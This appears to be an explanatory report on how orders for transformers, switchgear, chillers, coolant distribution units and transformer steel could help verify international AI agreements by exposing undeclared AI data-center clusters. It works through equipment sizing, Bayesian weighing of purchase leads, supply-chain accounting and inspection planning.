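# Power and cooling equipment purchases as evidence of undeclared AI clusters

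## What a large AI cluster has to buy

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised chips, wired together to train or run AI models. The biggest clusters draw as much electricity as a large city, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. So besides chips, the owner has to buy transformers and switchgear to bring the power in, an industrial-size cooling plant, and often generators. These purchases might reveal an undeclared cluster, which is one that its owner has not reported to the body or state entitled to know about it.

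If governments agree to limit AI development, each will want assurance that the others are complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how to provide it, treating well-resourced states as the likely violators. The paper proposes locating computing hardware mainly by tracking AI chips from the factory, because few firms make them, secret data centers may be hard to find, and several sites can train one model jointly. Putting chip tracking first seems right, but it depends on stopping smuggling. Untracked chips still need power and cooling, and the paper also recommends monitoring data centers.

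The research group Epoch AI compiles a database of AI data centers from announcements, permits and satellite images. Its *Methodology* estimates that the database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%). Much of the rest is probably just smaller or not yet catalogued. Purchases could reveal a site earlier than satellite images can, because equipment is ordered before there is anything to photograph. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) records that chillers stood beside the first building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, by late June 2025, about three months before the building was fully running. The chillers were ordered earlier still, and some equipment of this kind takes years to arrive.

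The reference cluster used as an example here has an IT load of 200 megawatts (MW), the power that the computers alone draw. Its facility load, which adds cooling and electrical losses, is about 250 MW.

### From the power line to the rack

NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* describes a template for builders of large sites. Electricity arrives on a transmission line at 230,000 volts (230 kV), and the main transformers reduce the voltage to 34.5 kV. A transformer has coils around a shared iron core, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of the voltages.

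Designers lower the voltage in stages and keep it high for as much of the route as they can, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. At 230 kV, the reference cluster's whole load draws about 660 amperes in each of three conductors. At 480 volts, which much of the equipment near the racks uses, it would draw over 300,000 amperes in each.

Power then passes through the switchgear, which consists of the breakers, switches and fuses that route current around the site and cut it off when there is a fault. NVIDIA's design has four sets of main switchgear, any three of which can carry the load. From there, 34.5 kV cables loop around the buildings to smaller transformers, which lower the voltage to 480 volts for the halls and 4,160 volts for the chillers.

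Inside the halls, enclosed metal bars called busways carry current to the racks, where power shelves convert it from alternating to direct current for the chips. Each computing rack in Vertiv's *6x 1.2MW NVIDIA DGX SuperPODs* (2024), a 7 MW design, draws 130 kW and has eight 33 kW shelves, about twice the capacity it needs.

When the grid fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over at once and supply power until backup generators, usually diesel, start up. Vertiv's design has UPS units for the computing load. NVIDIA's design has them for the central network and its cooling, but not for the main load of GPUs, the chips that do the AI computing. An owner who can tolerate an interrupted training run can avoid buying a lot of equipment by leaving the GPUs without a UPS.

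Some sites generate their own power. NVIDIA's pattern connects on-site generators to the 34.5 kV switchgear, downstream of the main transformers. A site that made all its own electricity would not need to step power down from a transmission line, although its generators would usually come with their own transformers.

### From the chips to the outside air

Liquid carries most of the heat away. It flows through cold plates that sit on the chips, then to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which uses a pump and heat exchanger to pass the heat to the building's water loop. The coolant and the building's water never mix, so the fine channels in the cold plates stay clean.

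The equipment needed to release the heat outdoors depends on temperature. In Trane's *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1 GW AI Factory*, a cooling manufacturer's design for Albuquerque, New Mexico, coolant reaches the racks at 30 °C and leaves at 40 °C, and the building's water returns from the CDUs at 36 °C. On a 40 °C afternoon, that water cannot shed its heat to the air because the air is hotter. A chiller, which is a refrigeration machine, cools the water back to 26 °C and moves the heat into another loop at about 53 °C. Dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans, can then release that heat into the outside air. Air-cooled chillers do both jobs in one outdoor machine.

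When the weather is cool enough, the dry coolers can do all the cooling and the chillers can stay off. Newer chips make this possible in warmer weather. NVIDIA specifies coolant at 45 °C for its current Vera Rubin racks. With the 4-degree gap that Trane allows across a CDU, the building's water has to be cooled only to 41 °C. Dry coolers can manage that on a mild day, but hardly in 40 °C heat. DataCenterNews, a trade outlet, reports that builders in cooler regions may be able to leave out refrigeration, while hot places may still need it at peak temperatures.

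### Sizing the reference cluster

The sums start from the IT load:

200 MW of IT load × 1.25 overhead = 250 MW of facility load

250 MW ÷ 0.95 power factor = about 263 MVA

The power factor accounts for the part of the current that does no useful work because alternating current and voltage do not rise and fall exactly together. A transformer has to carry that part too, so manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA). At a power factor of 0.95, the value in Trane's *Built to Power Data Centers at Scale*, one MVA of transformer capacity carries 0.95 MW of useful power.

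The overhead of 1.25 is more open to argument. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates that the computers take 70 to 90% of a data center's power, and the midpoint gives 1.25. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at peak for giant cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. A Siemens design for Vera Rubin racks needs 136 MW for 100 MW of IT load, according to Panel Builder US's *Siemens and Partners Develop Reference Architecture Purpose-Built for NVIDIA AI Data Centers*. So 1.25 suits an efficient builder but may be too low for a secret one. At 1.4, the facility load would be 280 MW, or 295 MVA.

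| Equipment | Sum | Units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main transformers, 150 MVA | 263 ÷ 150 = 1.8, so two and a spare | 3 |
| Small transformers, 2.5 MVA | 263 ÷ 2.5 | about 105, before spares |
| Backup generators, 3 MW | 250 ÷ 3 | about 84 |
| Chillers, 3.5 MW of heat each | 200 ÷ 3.5 | about 57, if all heat goes through chillers |
| CDUs, 1 to 2 MW | 200 ÷ 2 and 200 ÷ 1 | 100 to 200 |

Three main transformers of 150 MVA each are a reasonable choice. Two of them can carry 300 MVA, enough even at the higher overhead. Keeping one spare among three is an old arrangement, as in Schneider Electric's *Reference Design 101* (2016), which has three 40 MVA transformers for a 56 MW site. A 150 MVA rating also fits NVIDIA's main switchgear, since 2,500 amperes at 34.5 kV comes to 149 MVA. But with four sets of switchgear, one of them spare, a buyer could just as well order four transformers of about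 90 MVA, slightly below the 100 MVA or so at which the term "large power transformer" begins to apply.

The count of 105 small transformers is a minimum because it excludes spares. Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 100* supplies power through three parallel 2.5 MW chains, one of them spare. The newer *EcoStruxure Reference Design 109* uses four 3 MW chains, also with one spare. Spares in these proportions would raise the count to roughly 140 to 160. New technology may later reduce the number needed. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes a unit for future sites that converts grid power to 800-volt direct current in a single step, which would replace many of the small transformers with electronics.

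The generator count is much less certain, because it assumes that the owner wants to keep the whole site running through a blackout. In NVIDIA's example of a 250 MW-class site, the central network and its cooling draw only 22.8 MW. Eight 3 MW generators would cover that, and the two spares NVIDIA calls for bring the total to ten. Restarting the cooling of the GPU halls would take some more, but the total would still be far below 84. Epoch AI also finds that a growing number of the largest sites have backup capacity well below their full load.

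The number of chillers varies just as widely. Trane's *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1GW AI Factory* describes an air-cooled version of its design with chillers that handle 2.93 MW each, so the reference cluster would need 68. Trane's large water-cooled model handles 10.24 MW, so 20 would be enough. Trane's full plant, with spares and a separate circuit for air cooling, has 14 chillers for every 102.4 MW of IT load, or about 28 for a cluster of this size. In a cool climate, the cluster could need none. A search for 84 generators and 57 chillers might therefore miss a cluster with a dozen generators and no chillers.

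CDUs are harder to leave out, because liquid-cooled racks cannot run without them or something that does the same job. Trane uses 1.6 MW units, so the reference cluster would need 125, before spares. But Trane groups them into pods of up to six (9.6 MW), and a supplier might count a pod as one item. The capacity of the largest CDU on the market also rose from about 100 kW to 10 MW in five years, so a count of CDUs doesn't show how much cooling was bought unless their capacity is known.

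### What the cluster could hold

The reference cluster is close in size to the first two buildings at Abilene, which together have an IT load of 206 MW and, by Epoch AI's estimate, hold about 50,000 NVIDIA GB200-generation chips each. Calculating from rack power gives nearly the same number of chips. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kW for 72 chips, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other IT equipment. That comes to 1.9 kW per chip, or about 105,000 chips for 200 MW.

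Vera Rubin chips draw more power. At Trane's figure of 190 to 230 kW per rack, the same calculation gives 55,000 to 66,000 chips. NVIDIA quotes 40,000 per 100 MW with a package of power-saving measures, which would be 80,000 for the reference cluster. The chips are also far faster. The two Abilene buildings match about 255,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips in computing performance, whereas 200 MW of Rubin chips would match roughly 500,000 to 700,000. The transformers and chillers would look the same in either case, so an equipment order is a fair measure of a cluster's power but a poor measure of its computing performance unless the chip generation is known.

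The reference cluster is large but not exceptional for 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, with an IT load of 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW and the whole of Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The reference cluster is about a fifth the size of New Carlisle and twice the size at which Epoch AI generally starts tracking a site.

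In Epoch AI's cost model, each gigawatt of IT load costs $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. At that rate, 200 MW costs $5.2 billion for servers and networks and $2.4 billion for the rest, which includes the power and cooling equipment.

### Made to order or from a catalogue

How easily an outsider could trace a purchase depends partly on whether the supplier makes the equipment to order. Manufacturers design each main transformer for one customer's voltages and site and start building it only after the order, so they know its rating, voltages and usually its destination well before delivery. They also ship large gas turbines to fill individual orders. Switchgear is only partly custom, because manufacturers assemble standard modules to a drawing for a particular site.

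Small transformers and diesel generators are catalogue products that dealers may hold in stock and owners can resell. Chillers also come in standard models, though makers configure the largest for each site. An operator can also rent a chiller. Trane has a rental business with 150 locations and advertises it as a way to avoid long waits for new equipment.

An outsider would also want to know who else buys the item. CDUs are made to cool computers, so a large order for them greatly narrows the possible buyers, as does a large order for rack power shelves. Data centers, hospitals and chip plants all buy UPS units. Industries of every kind buy transformers, switchgear, generators, chillers and dry coolers, and Trane likens the demands of a large AI campus to those of a semiconductor plant or a midsized city.

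The three main transformers are the easiest items to trace because they are few, custom-built and hard to disguise, but a steelworks might order the same three. The CDUs are better evidence of computing, but they are harder to trace because the cluster needs a hundred or more of them and several makers sell standard models.

An owner can also avoid buying main transformers by splitting the cluster across several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about covert training spread over many sites, and give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site. At about 2 kW per chip, as at Abilene, such a site has an IT load of about 10 MW and needs only about 13 MVA of transformer capacity. Twenty such sites would equal the reference cluster and use about as many small transformers and CDUs as it does, but no large power transformers.

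## How a purchase becomes evidence

An analyst who learns of an order for large transformers can judge it in two ways. One is to weigh that order alone, by asking how much more often undeclared clusters lead to such orders than other projects do. The other is to add up what the manufacturers produced, subtract what went to known users, and see how much is unaccounted for.

### Weighing one purchase

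Weighing starts from the base rate, which is the share of all purchases of a given kind that belong to undeclared clusters. The evidence then shifts the odds by its likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. This is Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that buyers place 2,000 orders for large power transformers in a year, and that one of them is for an undeclared cluster. (All the numbers in this example are made up.) An analyst flags each order whose delivery address matches no known utility, power station, factory or declared data center. The flag catches 90% of orders for undeclared clusters, since a few owners would use a real factory as cover. It also catches 5% of the other orders, because of new mines, dealers and badly recorded addresses. The likelihood ratio is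 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, and the prior odds are 1 to 1,999, so:

(1 ÷ 1,999) × 18 = 0.009

The flagged orders include about 100 false leads, and there is a 90% chance that they also include the order the analyst is looking for. Any one flagged order therefore has about a 0.9% chance of being that order.

A flagged order is unlikely to be for an undeclared cluster because ordinary orders are so common. Narrowing the search can therefore help as much as improving the screen. If other intelligence pointed to a country whose buyers place only 200 of the orders, the chance for a flagged order there would be about 8%.

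Analysts can easily consider how well the evidence fits their suspicion but forget to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the suspicion were false. American officials made this mistake with the aluminum tubes that Iraq sought in 2001, which suited artillery rockets at least as well as uranium centrifuges.

The 90% detection rate and the 5% false-alarm rate would be hard to establish. Analysts could measure the false-alarm rate by running the screen over past orders, nearly all of which were ordinary. Measuring the detection rate would require a collection of known undeclared clusters, which nobody has.

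The false-alarm rate of a screen for transformer orders should be measured, because theoretical estimates can be far too low. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looked for the regular pulse of AI training in recordings from power lines. A textbook formula, which assumes that background noise is the same every hour, predicted false alarms in 0.12 of 120 hours at one site. The actual number was between 37 and 110 hours, depending on the setting. If the screen for transformer orders had a false-alarm rate of 10% instead of 5%, it would produce 200 false leads, and each flagged order would have only a 0.45% chance of being a true lead.

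### Signs that share a cause

A second sign can help a great deal. Suppose the analyst also learns which buyers ordered enough CDUs for a large cluster. If 80% of undeclared clusters show this sign but only 4% of the other flagged orders do, the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds rise to 0.009 × 20 = 0.18, a probability of about 15%, and about four false leads remain.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that an ordinary order with one sign is no more likely than other ordinary orders to have the other. This assumption seems reasonable for CDUs, because a mine at an unlisted address has no more use for them than any other mine.

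Now suppose the second sign is instead that the address has no planning record, and that 80 of the 1,999 ordinary orders show it. That is 4% again, so this sign alone also has a ratio of 20. But whoever compiled the list of known sites probably worked from planning records, so a site missing from the records will often be missing from the list too. Say 60 of those 80 orders are among the 100 the analyst has already flagged. Within the flagged group, the ratio is then only 0.80 ÷ 0.60 = 1.3. The chance rises from 0.9% to 1.2%, and multiplying the odds by 20 would overstate it about thirteenfold.

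| Orders remaining | For the undeclared cluster | For anything else | Chance per order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All orders in the year | 1 | 1,999 | 0.05% |
| Unlisted address | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Unlisted address and CDU order | 0.72 | 4 | 15% |
| Unlisted address and no planning record | 0.72 | 60 | 1.2% |

Other industrial sites also buy much of a cluster's equipment together. A steelworks that orders main transformers will order main switchgear too, so once the analyst knows about the transformers, the switchgear adds almost no evidence of a cluster. Things that look separate can also be linked. When Parshall compared neighbouring building meters at the California Institute of Technology, sudden changes in load coincided 1,773 times in a week, against the 995 expected if the meters had been independent.

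Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) had to deal with shared causes when it estimated how much AI computing power smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. It uses H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing performance. One estimate follows chips leaving legitimate supply chains and has a median of 530,000. The other follows sellers inside China and has a median of 700,000. Together they give 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is narrower than the range of either estimate alone. Part of that narrowing may be unjustified, because the two estimates draw on several of the same cases and probably count some of the same chips. Within the estimate for sellers, Epoch AI did give the different parts of 2025 a shared error, because treating them as independent would have made the range too narrow.

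### Accounting for everything sold

Accounting avoids the need to judge individual buyers. The sum is simple:

residue = output − deliveries to known users

Comparing purchases with installed equipment works best when there are few records to check and the count is exact. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs after its founding in 2023, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. NVIDIA catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is more than a third of the total, which is hard to explain as miscounting. However, the claim that the GPUs were diverted to China is still an allegation, and Epoch AI's estimate of how many went there has a lower bound of zero.

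Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

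At Abilene's power per chip, a million chips would fill about ten reference clusters. Older chips draw less power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus at 200,000 chips and 300 MW, and at that rate a million chips would fill six reference clusters.

The upper limit also assumes that known owners have no undeclared clusters. A well-known company could own one without adding to the residue. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had placed only 15% of the chips in identified facilities, though the catalogue has presumably grown since to the 46% of capacity mentioned earlier.

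Some of the residue can also come from calculation errors and from the timing of recorded sales. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in how it subtracted Oracle's chips, which had inflated both the "Other" category and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. That was only about 5% of the world total, but it equals nearly four reference clusters with Abilene's generation of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies mainly on vendors' revenue, which is recorded when hardware reaches the vendor's immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, so a chip can count as sold weeks or months before anyone switches it on.

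These are the difficulties with a product that has essentially one use. For transformers, the total is far larger compared with the thing sought. Christoffersen (2025), in *Quantifying global power transformer demand and supply amid accelerated grid modernization*, estimates the 2025 world market for transformers above 10 MVA at 2,672 GVA, where a GVA is 1,000 MVA. The reference cluster's three main transformers come to 0.45 GVA:

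0.45 ÷ 2,672 = 0.017%, or about one part in 6,000

A 1% error in the total would be about 27 GVA, enough for 59 such purchases. The reference cluster's 105,000 chips are about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in the chip accounts, which is about 30 times its share of one year's transformer market.

The real error is probably well above 1%. Christoffersen estimated demand from the growth of power grids and supply from a review of 324 factories. The factories' rated capacity exceeded demand, even though buyers faced a shortage and prices had risen sharply. Christoffersen attributes this to the factories producing less than their rated capacity or to the model overstating what they can make.

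Subtracting the known users would be harder still. Five companies account for slightly over half of NVIDIA's data center revenue, according to NVIDIA disclosures collected by Epoch AI, whereas the biggest users of transformers are power grids, so an accountant would need delivery records from utilities all over the world. There are also many more sellers, since about 130 companies can make transformers above 100 MVA, while TSMC makes almost all advanced chips. Comparing exporters' figures with importers' figures (mirror statistics) has similar problems.

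If the accountant did find missing transformers, the most likely explanation would be an unrecorded substation. Almost any missing AI chip is a possible concern, but an analyst would still have to weigh a missing transformer as described above, starting from a low base rate.

Accounting for electrical equipment is more promising at the scale of one site. If a company declares a 500 MW campus but receives transformers for 750 MW, the extra 250 MW equals the reference cluster's whole facility load. Spare transformers make even this comparison less clear. The reference cluster needs 263 MVA of transformer capacity and its owner buys 450 MVA, so an honest owner with the same arrangement would also appear to have about 70% too much.

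### What is being established

Anyone who suspects an undeclared cluster needs different evidence to answer each of three questions: whether someone is building something large, whether it is a data center, and whether it is an AI cluster that the owner should have declared but did not.

Main transformers mostly help answer the first question, and CDUs the second. Electricity records fall in between, because a cluster's steady load looks like that of a cryptocurrency mine or a factory that runs continuously. Mines can be very large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, including sites of up to 500 MW.

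A visit can settle whether a suspected site is a large data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that anyone inside one will recognise it immediately. It suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has been secretly converted into a data center. If there are that few possible sites, inspectors don't need purchase records to decide which to visit.

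An equipment order alone cannot show that a cluster is undeclared, because declared and undeclared clusters buy the same CDUs, and a CDU order raises the odds of both equally. To tell them apart, the analyst must compare the delivery address with a register of declared sites, which is why the example above started with the address. Even if the address matches a declared site, that site may contain undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends checking declared data centers for hidden rooms that could house such chips, and suggests using suppliers' public statements and private records to find hidden data centers.

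### What a weak lead is good for

A 0.9% chance is too low to justify accusing a government, but it may justify buying a satellite image. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW if the owner doesn't try to hide them, and the reference cluster is 25 times that size. Checking 100 addresses is also much less work than searching a whole country. An image provides information independent of the supplier. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, recommends images as an independent check on data center listings, which vary in accuracy.

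Inspections cost more, and Parshall works out how many an inspector would need. The paper considers a training run split into small "islands" of 16 H100 chips, each drawing about 26 kW behind the electricity meter of a larger business. About 235,000 sites in the United States could hide one. If a run uses *S* islands among *N* possible sites, and each visit to the right site succeeds with probability *d*, then the number of random visits needed for a chance *g* of finding at least one island is:

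*k* = *N* × [1 − (1 − *g*)^(1/*S*)] ÷ *d*

A run of 10^26 operations within two years needs about 130 islands. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming that a visit to an island always detects it, the inspector has to visit about 2.3% of the sites, or fewer than 3,000 a year. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. If there were only one island to find, the inspector would have to visit 95% of the sites, or about 112,000 a year.

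The reference cluster is a single site, so an inspector choosing at random among the 2,000 orders in the transformer example would need 1,800 visits for a 90% chance of finding it. An inspector working from the flagged list would need about 101 visits for the same chance. This reduces the number of visits by a factor of about 18, which is the likelihood ratio. The ratio therefore measures how much inspection work a sign saves, even when each lead is very probably false.

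Adding the CDU sign shortens the list to about five visits. But it lowers the chance of success to 72%, because some undeclared clusters lack one sign or the other. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the owner has to lose. In the rule that Parshall uses, a rational owner will cheat only if:

probability of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 90% chance of being caught deters an owner if the penalty exceeds about 11% of the gain. At a 72% chance, the penalty has to exceed about 39%. An owner who expects a decisive advantage from a secret cluster might accept either risk, so it could be worth checking all 100 leads.

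Visits can also fail. If an inspector had only a 50% chance of recognising the cluster on each visit, one pass through the flagged list would find it 45% of the time. Repeat visits would help less than the formula implies because their failures can share a cause. Parshall warns that an owner who hid something well from one inspection has probably hidden it well from the next. An inspector with full access could hardly overlook 100,000 chips, so for a cluster of this size the bigger risks are a false delivery address and a refusal to let the inspector in.

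If the cluster were split into twenty 10 MW sites, with no large power transformers to trace, each site would be near the limit of what satellites can reliably pick out. But the inspector would have to find only one of them, and by the same formula, a 95% chance of doing so would require visits to 14% of the candidate sites. Scher and Thiergart note that many existing data centers have enough power to host parts of a distributed cluster. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide were above 10 MW. If all twenty sites were among them, 47 to 184 successful visits would be enough. If the sites were in converted factories instead, the pool would be much larger, and a list of addresses that had received CDUs would save the most work.

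## Large power transformers

An owner who builds the cluster on one site, instead of splitting it across twenty small ones, will usually need large power transformers. Each can weigh more than 100 tons, and buying one creates paperwork from the first specification to delivery. How useful that paperwork would be to a monitor (anyone looking for undeclared clusters) depends mostly on how many companies hold it and whether it names the cluster's owner.

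### From specification to delivery

The buyer first writes a specification, which sets the capacity in MVA, the voltage on each side and the acceptable energy losses. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014), American utilities then vet manufacturers, which includes auditing their factories and can take several years. Manufacturers that pass may bid, and each bidder works out a design to estimate a price. Several companies therefore see the specification, although only one gets the order. Outsiders learn much less, because most American utilities do not announce the winner and the bid terms normally require everyone to keep the result confidential. An owner who wanted secrecy could skip the bidding and approach a single manufacturer.

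The manufacturer's engineers then balance the cost of copper, steel and oil against electrical losses. They also check that the factory can build the transformer and that a carrier can move it. The department quotes an industry estimate that manufacturers build only about 1.3 transformers per design, so an order for three identical units, like the reference cluster's, is larger than usual.

Workers stack thin sheets of special steel to make the core and wind insulated copper into coils that fit around it. They then dry the core and coils in an oven because moisture weakens the insulation. The steel tank has to be ready before the drying ends, or the insulation will start absorbing moisture again. After final assembly, engineers check the voltage ratio, the power rating and the impedance, which limits the current during a fault, and buyers sometimes send their own staff to watch.

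A transformer's serial number appears on its test certificate and on the nameplate on its tank. An inspector at a declared data center could copy the number and ask the manufacturer how many identical units the same buyer ordered. If the buyer ordered six and the site had three, the inspector would want to see the other three.

Moving the transformer creates a different kind of record. The department lists a 75 MVA transformer at 110 tons and a 300 MVA one at 170 tons, so a 150 MVA unit probably weighs between the two. Even after crews drain the oil and remove outside parts such as the radiators, the load may exceed the roughly 100 tons that a railway normally carries. The heaviest transformers travel on special rail cars called Schnabel cars, and North America had only about 30 of them in 2014. If the transformer goes by road, the carrier needs a permit from every state on the route, and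 officials may have to inspect bridges or close roads.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | What a monitor could learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification and bids | Tender documents | Buyer and bidders | Rating, voltages and usually the site |
| Design | Design file | Manufacturer | Number of identical units |
| Core and windings | Material purchases | Manufacturer and its suppliers | Little about the end user |
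| Testing | Test certificate with serial number | Manufacturer and buyer | The exact rating of one identifiable unit |
| Transport | Heavy-haul permits, rail car rental | Carrier and authorities | Route and destination |

The heavy-haul permit may be the most useful of these records, because the carrier has to get approval for the roads it will actually use, even if the buyer gave the manufacturer a false address. The permit is less reliable as evidence if the government that issues it is also hiding the cluster.

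Replacing one ordinary (three-phase) transformer with three lighter single-phase units would also weaken this trail. The department describes an emergency replacement of this type, equivalent to 600 MVA and weighing about 125 tons, which crews moved and installed in less than a week. Single-phase units for the reference cluster would be much smaller. Ordinary rail cars could probably carry them, but trucks would still need a permit.

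### Would watching the steel work better?

The steel in the core looks worth tracking because few companies make it. The alternating current reverses the core's magnetism 100 or 120 times a second, which would waste a lot of energy as heat in ordinary steel. Manufacturers therefore use grain-oriented electrical steel, which is processed so that its crystals line up in the direction that magnetises easily. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2025) estimates in *Building the Future Transmission Grid* that this steel makes up more than 20% of the cost of a large power transformer.

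*Grain Oriented Electrical Steel* (Lemaître and Belgrand, 2014) lists eleven main producers of this steel worldwide. *Price War in Grain-Oriented Electrical Steel Ripples Through Producers*, in Magnetics Magazine, reports that only two remain in Europe and one in the United States. Asking about a dozen steelmakers for their sales records seems much easier than asking every transformer manufacturer.

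However, a steelmaker sells to transformer factories and core makers, and has no reason to know where the finished transformers will go. The cluster's share of the steel is also tiny. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, a transformer of 300 to 500 MVA needs 170,000 to 220,000 pounds of core steel, or 77 to 100 tonnes. At that rate:

450 MVA × 0.20 to 0.26 tonnes per MVA = about 90 to 117 tonnes

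Smaller transformers need more steel per MVA, so 120 tonnes is a reasonable working figure for the three. Mysteel's *Will China's high-end silicon steel enter 'Red Ocean' competition?* puts China's consumption of grain-oriented steel at 2.38 million tonnes in 2024. A 1% error in that figure would equal the steel needed for nearly 200 reference clusters.

Transformer steel is not hard to get either. Its price doubled between 2021 and 2023, but producers have since built too much capacity. The European Commission's *Notice of initiation of a safeguard investigation* (2026) estimates the world's spare capacity at about 630,000 tonnes, which is 64% more than the EU consumes. That is enough for the main transformers of about 5,000 reference clusters. In 2026, Thyssenkrupp shut its French plant from June to September because it had lost many orders to cheap imports.

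China has added much of the capacity. The IEA's estimate that China accounts for about a third of world production looks out of date. Mysteel's figures imply that China made about 2.9 million tonnes in 2024, while Lemaître and Belgrand put the entire world market at 2.1 million tonnes a decade earlier. SMM's *Demand Surge! Boosting China's 2025 Annual Export Volume of Electrical Steel* (2025) projected Chinese exports of over 700,000 tonnes that year. A monitor with the sales records of every Western steelmaker would still miss most of the market.

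Material flows are more useful for estimating how much equipment a whole country can build. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) uses them this way because data on factory output is often proprietary. It calculates the tonnes of each material in a GVA of equipment, then estimates how much equipment the available materials would allow. Under high growth in demand, it projects that the United States will be about 270 GVA short by 2030. The model covers inverters and UPS units as well as transformers, and copper runs short before steel. A similar estimate might show that a closed country makes far more transformers than it reports, but the reference cluster's main transformers would fall within any such model's margin of error.

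One advantage of tracking the steel is that small transformers need it too. By Yao and Dvorkin's figures for data center transformers, the cluster's 263 MVA of small units would contain about 117 tonnes of steel, including steel outside the cores. An owner who split the cluster across many sites would still need that steel, but it would be no easier to identify.

A new European rule may link the steel to particular transformers. In September 2026, the EU imposed provisional duties on electrical steel and transformer cores. Breeze in Busan's *Europe’s Electrical-Steel Safeguard Now Reaches Inside the Transformer* (2026) reports that the duties also apply to the cores inside certain finished transformers. 홍's *EU, 완성 변압기까지 ‘관세 그물’…K전력기기 새 변수* (2026) gives the rate for built-in cores as €1,140 a tonne, which would add about €137,000 to the cost of the reference cluster's three transformers.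 Manufacturers do not yet know how they will have to prove a core's weight and origin. If customs officers record the weight, they will have a rough measure of each transformer's capacity, linked to a named importer.

Other inputs are less promising. Bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current through the wall of the tank, are usually custom-made for one transformer. Their maker would know the voltage and current, but it sells them to the transformer factory. The factories also need specialised machinery, which can take two to four years to procure, according to a Hitachi Energy executive in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026). Orders for that machinery could give early warning that a country was building its own transformer industry, but they would not point to a data center.

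### How concentrated the industry is

If a handful of companies made nearly all large transformers, a monitor could simply ask each of them for its order book. Trade coverage can give the impression that this is so. S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026) calls Hitachi Energy the world's biggest transformer maker. The U.S. Department of Energy reported in 2014 that manufacturers and analysts saw ABB, Siemens and Alstom Grid as the dominant suppliers. (Hitachi has since taken over ABB's transformer business, and Alstom Grid now belongs to GE Vernova.)

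Christoffersen, an analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy, tested this by counting factories. The census drew on bills of lading (documents that carriers issue for cargo), public tender results, government databases of manufacturing licences and major buyers' lists of approved suppliers. Satellite images showed each factory's size and any recent extensions. The 324 plants in the census belong to 196 manufacturers in 51 countries. Most of this information came from outside the manufacturers, so a monitor could compile a similar list without their help.

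Rystad Energy now counts about 400 plants and more than 260 manufacturers, with a capacity of 4,700 GVA a year, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. Rystad's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) forecasts that the industry will add nearly 200 GVA of annual capacity in 2026. Capacity grew by just 1.8% in 2025, however, so new factories can explain only a little of the increase in the count. Unless Rystad widened its definition, its first census probably missed dozens of plants. Most of them must be small, but a small plant might still be able to supply everything a secretive buyer needs.

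Figures for individual companies are old, but they also suggest a fragmented industry. The U.S. Department of Energy put ABB's capacity at about 200 GVA a year in 2011 and Alstom Grid's at 130 GVA. It gave 120 GVA for Hyundai's main plant in South Korea and more than 100 GVA for each of China's three largest manufacturers. These add up to about 750 GVA, or 16% of Rystad's world total for 2025. The companies have grown since then, but they would need more than three times that combined capacity to account for half the total.

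Fewer suppliers can build transformers as size and voltage increase. Of the roughly 130 companies that can build units above 100 MVA, only about 32 make units above 1,000 MVA. The United States had eight power transformer manufacturers in 2013, and four could build units above 345 kV. Before 2010, American factories that were nominally capable of this may never have done it, and many lacked the cranes, ovens or test equipment to build units of 300 MVA or 345 kV.

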